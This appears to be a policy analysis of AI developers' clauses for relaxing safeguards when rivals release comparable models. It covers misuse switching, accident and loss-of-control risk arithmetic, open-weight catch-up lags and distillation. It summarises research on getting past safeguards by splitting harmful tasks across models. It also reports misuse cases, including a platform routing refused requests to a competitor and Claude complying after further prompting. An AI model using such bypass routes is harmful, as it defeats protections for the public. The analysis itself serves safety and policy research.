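Microsoft's February 2025 framework resembles Meta's first one but is milder. To decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, Microsoft considers how much the model adds to currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. This is one of several factors, and Microsoft does not say that a competitor's model can be decisive. Open-weight models are also a more reliable basis for comparison than closed ones, since Microsoft can test them itself.

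Amazon uses its comparison with "existing tools" in its thresholds for both weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. If those tools include competitors' models, an Amazon model could stay below a threshold for the same reason as developer A's model under Meta's 2025 test.

Elon Musk's company xAI is not among the six. Its August 2025 framework relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, and a fixed score does not change when another company releases a model. But the framework binds xAI only loosely, because xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

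### What the European code allows

Developers can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code separates safety measures, such as refusals and filters, from security measures, which protect a model against theft and unauthorised access. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to let a developer set its security measures by comparison with open-weight models, but that it is less clear whether this applies to safety measures.

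The Code seems to allow Google's clause on security, as long as Google compares its model with open-weight ones. OpenAI's clause applies to safeguards in general and to any competitor, so it also covers cases where it is unclear what the Code allows.

Developers who sign the Code commit to safety measures that keep the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", which can be read in two ways. A developer might argue that its model's risk is acceptable because a rival's model already poses the same danger. A regulator might reply that the danger was never acceptable and that the developer has now added a second source of it. The Code also requires developers to define measurable risk levels by what a model can do, which a competitor's release would not affect. But it lets them add risk estimates and other measures to those definitions, and a risk estimate could well take competitors into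 account.

### Has a company used one of these clauses?

Williams and colleagues mention no case in which a company had invoked its clause by October 2025. This is stronger evidence that the clauses went unused at OpenAI and Anthropic than at the other companies. OpenAI would have had to announce an adjustment under its clause, and Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, so the public should have been able to notice. Google, Microsoft and Amazon attached no such duty to their clauses, so outsiders could hardly distinguish a model that stayed below a threshold because similar tools already existed from one that was never dangerous.

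In the two best-documented designations, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure that they were necessary, and OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra. Neither company pointed to a careless rival with an equally capable model, which is the situation the clauses are for. A rival's safeguards may also be hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so it is unclear whether their models lack comparable safeguards or the companies have not described them.

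## When does one developer's restriction leave total risk unchanged?

A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival is careless assumes that those safeguards no longer prevent much harm. That would be true if harm depended only on whether the capability was available somewhere. The assumption is plausible for some deliberate misuse, but it fails for most accidents. For loss of control, whether it holds depends on how dangerous the other developers already are.

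### What has to be true of misusers

Suppose a terrorist wants a model's help with a biological weapon. Developers A and B have equally capable models, and B's has weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which A could lower its safeguards to B's level without adding to the risk of misuse:

1. Misusers know about B's model.
2. They can switch to it with little trouble.
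3. They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider awareness and easy switching questionable, and think it unlikely that a second model would be of no use.

Misusers may not know about B's model because nobody has published what it can do. Someone who can't tell which model is the most dangerous may use the most famous one, even if it is less capable. A well-known company therefore has more reason to keep its safeguards than an obscure one, because more of the people it turns away will never have heard of the alternative.

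Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be harder. The misuser has to find enough computing power and get the software working, or find a company that will host the model. The model with the weakest safeguards may also be the least convenient to use. This somewhat weakens the sceptic's case, which is most persuasive when the rival's model has open weights.

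### Using both models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a misuser could combine a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that was less likely to refuse. On several kinds of harmful task, the two together succeeded far more often than either did alone. The capable model handled only innocuous parts of the work, so a developer that tested it alone could have found nothing wrong. The researchers relied partly on other AI models to write the test questions and judge the answers, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the gaps were large.

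This finding reverses the futility argument. A's model may add *more* risk if a careless rival's model is already available than if it weren't, because A's model supplies the ability that the rival's model lacks. But the finding does not support every restriction. Training A's model to refuse harmful requests would not help much if the misuser never sends it one. Limits on who may use the model, or monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, are more likely to work.

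Later work suggests that the benefit of combining models depends on how far apart they are in capability. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that the gain is generally smaller, though still significant, when the open-weight model is close to the frontier. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) extends the finding on combinations and builds on arguments against measuring safety one model at a time. A's restriction therefore probably does most to limit this gain while B is still behind, because a misuser has less use for A's model once B has caught up in every relevant ability.

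Outside the laboratory, people who misuse AI already divide work between models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps. Claude played thousands of invented people, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid human workers and edited profile pictures. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not stop the surveillance. In both cases people used models from more than one supplier, whereas the simple version of the argument assumes they choose only one. Neither case proves that the combination was more dangerous than one good model would have been.

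### How much misuse a restriction prevents

Suppose A's restriction shuts out everyone who would have misused its model. A share *q* of them switch to B's model and do as much harm with it, while the rest give up. The restriction then prevents a share 1 − *q* of the misuse. Out of 100 would-be misusers, it stops 40 if *q* is 0.6, but only 5 if *q* is 0.95.

In the earlier example with A and B, where *q* is 1, one unrestricted model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and a second added nothing. The table shows what happens at lower values of *q* when A restricts its model and B doesn't. The last column assumes that B's model is 80% as useful as A's to the people who switch.

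| Share who switch (*q*) | Misuse prevented | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Misuse prevented if B's model is 80% as useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 40% | 3.4 in 1,000 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 4.8 in 1,000 | 24% |
| 1 | None | 5 in 1,000 | 20% |

The restriction prevents eight times as much misuse when *q* is 0.6 as when it is 0.95, so people who disagree about *q* can reasonably disagree about whether to restrict. But preventing even a small share of misuse can matter a lot. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, lowering its annual chance from 5 to 4.8 in 1,000 saves 200 lives a year on average. A developer might accept considerable inconvenience to its customers for that.

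The last column shows that if B's model is slightly worse for the purpose, A's restriction prevents a fifth of the misuse even when every misuser switches. A sceptic therefore has to show that the rival's model is as good for the particular harmful task. A similar score on general tests does not establish this.

Real safeguards don't stop everyone, which reduces the benefit. If A's safeguards stop only half of the attempts, they prevent 20% of the misuse when *q* is 0.6 and 2.5% when it is 0.95. The people who switch may also be the most dangerous ones, which would reduce the benefit further. Suppose 10 of the 100 misusers are skilled and would do three quarters of the damage. If all 10 switch, along with 50 of the 90 amateurs, *q* is still 0.6, but the restriction prevents only about 11% of the damage, even if it stops everyone who doesn't switch.

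However, skilled people need a model less. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerned people with a basic scientific education, who might achieve nothing without help. For that threat, the most important factor is how readily amateurs switch to another model.

### Evidence on switching

Reports on misuse describe people who switched and people who didn't, but they don't give a rate from which anyone could calculate *q*.

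The clearest case of switching is in Anthropic's report. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The case shows how one competent intermediary can make switching easy for all its customers at once, because its software chooses the model and they don't have to know which one will answer.

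A second case from the same month is more encouraging. A researcher, also outside the regions Anthropic serves, spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave much less help than a stronger model would have, and that most of it was clerical. Anthropic sees only its own platform, so it can't rule out that the researcher also used a competitor's model.

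Some attackers also work hard to get access to a particular model. One hacktivist used Claude through stolen access keys for a month-long campaign against European political organisations. Another criminal spent about four days attacking roughly thirty AI companies in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. They probably would not have made this effort if any model would do, although stolen keys also save money and hide the user's identity.

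Well-funded groups can probably manage without any particular model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead. The wider operation had hundreds of staff and used locally run Chinese models, though the planners may have planned this campaign without a model. Either way, the refusal seems to have prevented very little. There was also little harm to prevent, since the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

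*Keep going bro you've got this*, from Cisco's security group Talos, examines records of prompts that malicious users had left on computers. One user abandoned a model that refused and completed the task with an uncensored one, but most users had no need to switch because they could talk the original model into helping. This makes *q* harder to estimate. If few misusers leave a company's platform, the company might conclude that they dislike the alternatives, when its safeguards are actually too weak to drive them away.

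Security companies that follow criminal forums report a lot of interest in unrestricted models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* claims that criminals now generate malicious code and phishing messages mostly in their own closed environments, which would imply a high *q*. In BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, uncensored models account for 22% of posts, and about 70% of those models are open-source models retrained to produce malicious content. Some are free, and others cost up to $990 a month. However, none of the popular ones BI.ZONE tested could produce a ready-to-use tool. Check Point's *The agentic era arrives* similarly reports that most forum users, who try both open-source and commercial models, struggle with poor quality and limited capabilities. These companies sell protection against such threats and have some interest in making them sound serious, so their reports of criminals'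 failures are perhaps more credible than their warnings.

People may also get better at switching to other models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic study of AI in cybercrime communities, predicts that criminal innovation will focus partly on jailbreaking models (getting them to ignore their safeguards) and retraining them.

The evidence is biased in both directions. An AI company mostly sees the misusers who stay, while someone who watches criminal forums mostly sees those looking for alternatives. A *q* near 0.95 seems plausible for organised groups and for customers of an intermediary like the one Anthropic found. For an amateur working alone it could easily be 0.6 or lower, but there is hardly any direct evidence about such people. Most of the cases concern cybercrime, scams or propaganda, where a failed attempt has few consequences and the misuser can try another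 model the next day, so they may be a poor guide to how someone trying to build a weapon would behave.

### Accidents

The number of users matters much more for accidents, such as the bad health advice and damage to users' mental health that Williams and colleagues cite. A person who receives dangerous medical advice from A's model wasn't looking for it, so if A prevents the mistake, they won't go to B's model to get it.

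Suppose a model without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and good safeguards cut this to one in five million. A has 200 million users, and B, which has no safeguards, has 100 million. Nobody uses both.

| What A does | People harmed by A's model | People harmed by B's model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its safeguards | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Drops its safeguards | 200 | 100 | 300 |
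| Keeps its safeguards and loses a tenth of its users to B | 36 | 120 | 156 |
| Withdraws its model, and all its users go to B | 0 | 300 | 300 |

A's safeguards are just as useful when B is careless. They prevent 160 cases of harm a year, and would still prevent 144 if they annoyed a tenth of A's users into leaving. But withdrawing the model altogether could increase harm, because ordinary users might switch to a poorly guarded one. The argument that rivals will release it anyway is therefore much stronger against withholding a model than against making it safer, at least for accidents.

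Structural risks, which arise from how models change the institutions and markets around them, might also grow with each additional risky model. They are harder to count because nobody can identify which users a safeguard protected.

### Loss of control

An AI system might one day act against its developer's wishes in a way that nobody could stop. This could happen without a misuser choosing a model, so each developer's system is a separate source of danger.

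If two developers each run an independent 1% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). Either developer could almost halve this total risk by withdrawing. Williams and colleagues add that the danger could be greater if several escaped systems interacted, for example by exchanging code or reinforcing each other's harmful behaviour.

The earlier example of three developers with an 80% probability each gives a very different result. In its original form, 80% is the chance that a developer builds a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and nine out of ten such systems would do so. The outcome depends only on the first such system, because a safe one would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one later. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and the total risk is 90% of that.

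| Developers | Total risk at 1% each | Added by the last developer | Total risk in the 80% example | Added by the last developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

In both examples, a developer increases total risk by its own risk multiplied by the chance that the others have not already decided the outcome. When each developer's risk is 1%, the others almost certainly have not, so the newcomer adds nearly its full risk. In the 80% example, the first powerful system decides the outcome, whether it is fatal or safe. There is only a 4% chance that neither of the other two developers builds one, so the third adds 4% of its own 72% risk.

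The sceptic is therefore right about the third developer only because the first two have already made disaster likely. Even then, 2.9 percentage points is an enormous risk if everyone could die. Whether the other developers' recklessness excuses it is a moral question. A developer that thinks its rivals are fairly safe cannot use this example, because its own restraint would remove most of the risk it poses.

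Both calculations also assume that developers succeed or fail independently, which is probably wrong because developers use similar methods. Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models' failures are correlated. If two developers with a 1% risk each always lost control in the same circumstances, the total risk would be 1%, and the second would add no risk. If they shared only half of those circumstances, the total would be 1.5%.

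Correlation has a similar effect in the 80% example. If a scientific obstacle stops either all the developers or none of them, the total risk is 72% however many there are. But correlation in whether their systems are fatal makes no difference, because only the first system counts. It would matter if the other developers continued after a safe first system. Three developers would then produce a total risk of 97.8% if their systems were fatal independently of each other, but 89.3% if either all or none were fatal.

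Correlation between developers' failures therefore reduces the risk that an extra developer adds, but it doesn't make the first developer safer. If A finds a dangerous flaw that B's system probably shares, A may achieve little by restricting its own system, but it could prevent a disaster by warning B.

### What a developer would have to know

Before relaxing a safeguard, a developer has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how the change would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that all three judgements are difficult.

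A developer can test any model that the public can use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models by agreement. But even after testing its own Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was unsure how dangerous it was. For an unreleased model, a developer may have only the rival's announcements, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. A developer that overestimates its rival may drop its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't yet exist.

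Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, partly because different techniques can give equally good protection. Published policies don't resolve this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks define risk levels and thresholds differently, and vary in how often they require tests and how fully they commit to safeguards. Two companies that both promise strong protection for high-risk models may differ in which models they count as high-risk and what protection they commit to.

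Companies have trouble judging even their own safeguards. When Anthropic investigated accounts linked to Chinese security agencies, it found that Claude had refused one request for a surveillance report but complied after further prompting, and in another case had complied across many sessions. Anthropic learned this from records of its users' activity, which a competitor would not normally see.

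The effect on total risk is the hardest to judge. For misuse, the developer would need to roughly estimate *q* and how useful the rival's model is for the particular harm, then decide how large an increase matters. OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's earlier clause relied on its share being "small", but neither company gave a number. A developer with an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three judgments right would get all of them right only 51% of the time.

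The errors are also likely to favor release. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe that its rival's model is very capable, that the rival's safeguards are poor, and that relaxing its own would do little harm, because each belief makes a cheaper or faster release easier to justify. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may also overrate their own safeguards, which would make it seem safe to weaken them a little.

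If the rival's model has open weights, A can test it directly, which leaves less to guess. But A would still have to estimate how many misusers will use that model, and it would still have a commercial interest in a high estimate.

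## How soon do rivals match a leading model?

The argument starts from the claim that rivals will soon have a comparable model. Researchers can test this by measuring the catch-up lag, which is the time until the first rival model matches a leading one. Most estimates for open-weight models fall between three and eight months, but the top American companies sometimes match each other's models within weeks.

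### Computing a lag

A rival's lag is the time between the release of the first leading model to reach a given score on a test and the release of the first rival to match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. The lag at a score of 150 was therefore 256 days.

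The measured lag depends heavily on the score chosen. Raising that score from 150 to 151.6, Kimi K2.6's own score, shortens the lag to 153 days. The first model to reach 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The leading score had hardly moved between August and November, so this small increase makes the starting date more than three months later.

Both figures are correct, but a developer deciding whether to withhold GPT-5 would have needed the longer one, which measures how long people who could only download models had to wait for one with GPT-5's general ability. The five-month figure measures how far out of date Kimi K2.6 was when it was released.

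The same method gives a much shorter lag for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic restricted as a precaution in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B passed it with 145.8 on 25 July, 64 days after Claude Opus 4's release. But these scores measure general ability, on which Claude Opus 4 was already behind OpenAI's o3, while Anthropic was worried about biological weapons. The lag doesn't show when another developer's model first offered the same help with such a weapon.

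### Epoch's averages

Epoch repeats the comparison for every day in a period so that the result doesn't depend on one pair of models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model released by then, finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since that date. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Epoch AI first put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, for January 2023 to October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it was four months. Epoch's test for catching up is lenient. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the 2026 average to six months, a bigger difference than the change from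 three months to four.

Earlier lags varied a lot. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, followed OpenAI's o1-preview after only four months. More recent estimates are longer than Epoch's average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 estimate of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture, and an October estimate of six to seven months on cyber capabilities. These tests are narrower, so they don't prove that open-weight models are falling further behind.

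Leading closed developers are much closer to each other. On Epoch's scores, Google and OpenAI overtook each other four times in under four months: Google in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI in March. The last three margins were between 0.3 and 1.1 points, far less than the uncertainty in each score, so the companies were practically level for much of that time.

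### One model, six lags

The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of score. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own benchmarks for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

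| Who compared | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | All its benchmarks together | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
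| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Z.ai's own comparison is the most favorable to its model. The two government bodies used different tasks but got closely matching results on cyber skills, which is some reason to trust the figure of about four months for short tasks.

### AISI's cyber study

In its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The easiest were suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest for an expert with ten years' experience. AISI also gave the models ten attempts each at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

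AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, which fits the newer range, but it was probably more than seven months behind on the simulated network. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and was not the best closed model for cyberattacks even when it came out.

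AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations. A model may also stall because it can't keep to a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against inferring lags in other capabilities from its results.

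The study also does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out between November 2025 and February 2026, before that jump. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open-source models might be only five to seven months behind.

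The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts would partly make up for a lower success rate, unless the model always got stuck at the same step.

### Why followers look closer than they are

A developer's own benchmarks can make its model look months more advanced than outside tests do. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on benchmarks chosen in advance, some of them not public, and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

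CAISI estimates an ability for each model (θ) and a difficulty for each task (δ), and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, this 460-point difference implies that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

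The gap varies greatly between tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. GPQA-Diamond is now too easy to separate the best models, and developers can tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models, so their true lead may be larger than public scores show.

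CAISI may have some interest in finding that Chinese models lag, since its parent agency, the standards body NIST, describes it as key to NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI describes its method, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimates are therefore more credible than a developer's.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

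The quickest well-documented case of catching up involves two closed models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed it was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber test. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

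OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On 13 May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 had also finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts. By this measure, OpenAI had caught up with the first version of Mythos Preview in just over two weeks.

By then, however, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The difference between three and six successes on the first network is weak evidence that one model is better, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

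Results on other tests were also mixed. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles, somewhat better than Mythos Preview's 65.6%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. OpenAI had apparently caught up on some skills but not others, so restricting Mythos Preview would still have withheld some ability to write exploits.

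GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but OpenAI (2026) released it with what it called its strongest safeguards to date, so the public did not get unrestricted use of its capabilities. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics cited the benchmark results and the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but this argument ignores the safeguards.

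### Three different lags

People who argue that a rival will release the same thing anyway may mean any of three lags: the time until a rival releases a closed model with safeguards, a closed model without effective safeguards, or an open-weight model. The simulated network gives an example of each. Moonshot first offered its model Kimi K3 as a closed service and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

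| Kind of rival | Model | Available from | Days after Mythos Preview's announcement | Completed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed, with strong safeguards | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 16 | 3 of 10 |
| Closed, with safeguards that didn't stop attacks | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 100 | 1 of 10 |
| Open weights | Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July 2026 | Up to 111 | 1 of 10 |

A misuser has to wait 16 days if OpenAI's safeguards fail easily, or until there is a model like Kimi K3 if they hold.

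Kimi K3 still trailed the leading US models, though. It completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack, barely more than Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. So the lag was just over three months for occasionally finishing the simulated attack, but more than five months for matching the average number of steps. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only occasionally.

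TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. Developers can also wait longer between offering a model as a closed service and releasing its weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to complete safety work. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

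A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. To know whether a restriction still prevents harm, a developer therefore has to work out when a rival first becomes good enough for the attack in question, which may be well before any rival matches the developer's own model.

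These lags may also depend partly on the restriction itself, since some followers learn from the leader's outputs.

### Biological weapons

The evidence is much thinner for the danger that prompted Anthropic's precaution in 2025. CAISI's science benchmarks mix biology with physics and chemistry. In CAISI's tests on GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. These scores suggest that the lag in answering science questions is close to zero, but answering exam questions is very different from guiding an amateur through the laboratory work needed to build a weapon.

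CAISI also asked models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail. That supports the premise that a rival's safeguards will be weaker. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

Anthropic's planning trial would better measure how far open-weight models lag if it included a group using the best one. Without such a trial, a developer worried about biological weapons has to guess from the lags in coding, mathematics and cyberattacks, which ranged from two months to almost seven for GLM-5.2 alone.

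## How much of a rival's capability is derived from the leader's models?

Some rivals catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own model (the student) on the outputs of a leading model (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. If a rival relies on distillation, how soon it catches up depends partly on whether the leader releases its model. Experiments show that distillation can transfer a lot of reasoning ability, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much of any particular rival's capability comes from it.

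### Learning from probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to transfer the ability of a large model to a small one that is cheaper to run. A model that sorts photographs normally learns from labels such as "dog". Once trained, it gives every possible label a probability. These probabilities contain more information than the label alone because they show which wrong answers are nearly right.

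Suppose the teacher gives one photograph a score (z) of 6 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for car. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the formula spreads the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives dog 95%, wolf 4.7% and car 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, it gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. The higher temperature makes it much easier for the student to learn that this dog looks more like a wolf than a car.

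Training then reduces a weighted average of two errors:

L = α · H(y, p_student) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p_teacher, p_student)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives a low probability to what it should have predicted. The first term compares the student's probabilities with the correct label, y. The second compares them with the teacher's, both computed at temperature T. α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term's effect on training scales as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to compensate. Later papers such as *KDExplainer* (2021) instead use the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the second term, which differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that the student can't change.

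In one test on 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network learned from the large one's output probabilities, it made 74.

### Learning from text

A language model similarly assigns probabilities to possible next words. But a company that sells access to its model usually returns only the text, so a rival sees the chosen words and not the probabilities. The rival can still train its student to predict each word of the teacher's answer, as if a person had written it, but the student gets less information from each answer. In the photograph example, "wolf" would come up only about once in 20 answers.

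Stanford's Alpaca, which Taori and colleagues released in March 2023, made this approach popular. They trained a small open model from Meta on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. The project cost less than $600, and in a small blind comparison people liked Alpaca's answers about as much as the OpenAI model's.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to test whether such imitators matched ChatGPT's capabilities. Crowd workers rated the imitators as competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had mostly copied its style and showed little improvement on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

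Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a more powerful base model, which is the model before specialised training. They added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's finished model. The second conclusion is more relevant now because the strongest rivals have powerful base models.

### Learning from worked reasoning

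Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives a student model much more to learn from. If a teacher model answers only "391" to 17 × 23, the student learns one fact. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51, and that the two add up to 391, the student sees a method it can use on other multiplication problems.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model contains an unusually clear comparison of two ways to improve a model. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It then trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, one with reinforcement learning and the other only on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly reasoning generated with R1. The table gives both versions'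 scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 32B | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen 32B | Examples from R1 | 72.6% |
| R1 | Mostly reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

Distillation closed more than three quarters of the gap between R1 and the version that learned by itself, and it took far less computing power than that version's reinforcement learning.

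A strong base model may need very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 27% to 57%, partly because they also made it reason for longer. The examples probably taught the model to use mathematics it already knew, since 1,000 seem too few to teach it that much. This would also explain why the weaker base models of 2023 gained so little from ChatGPT's answers.

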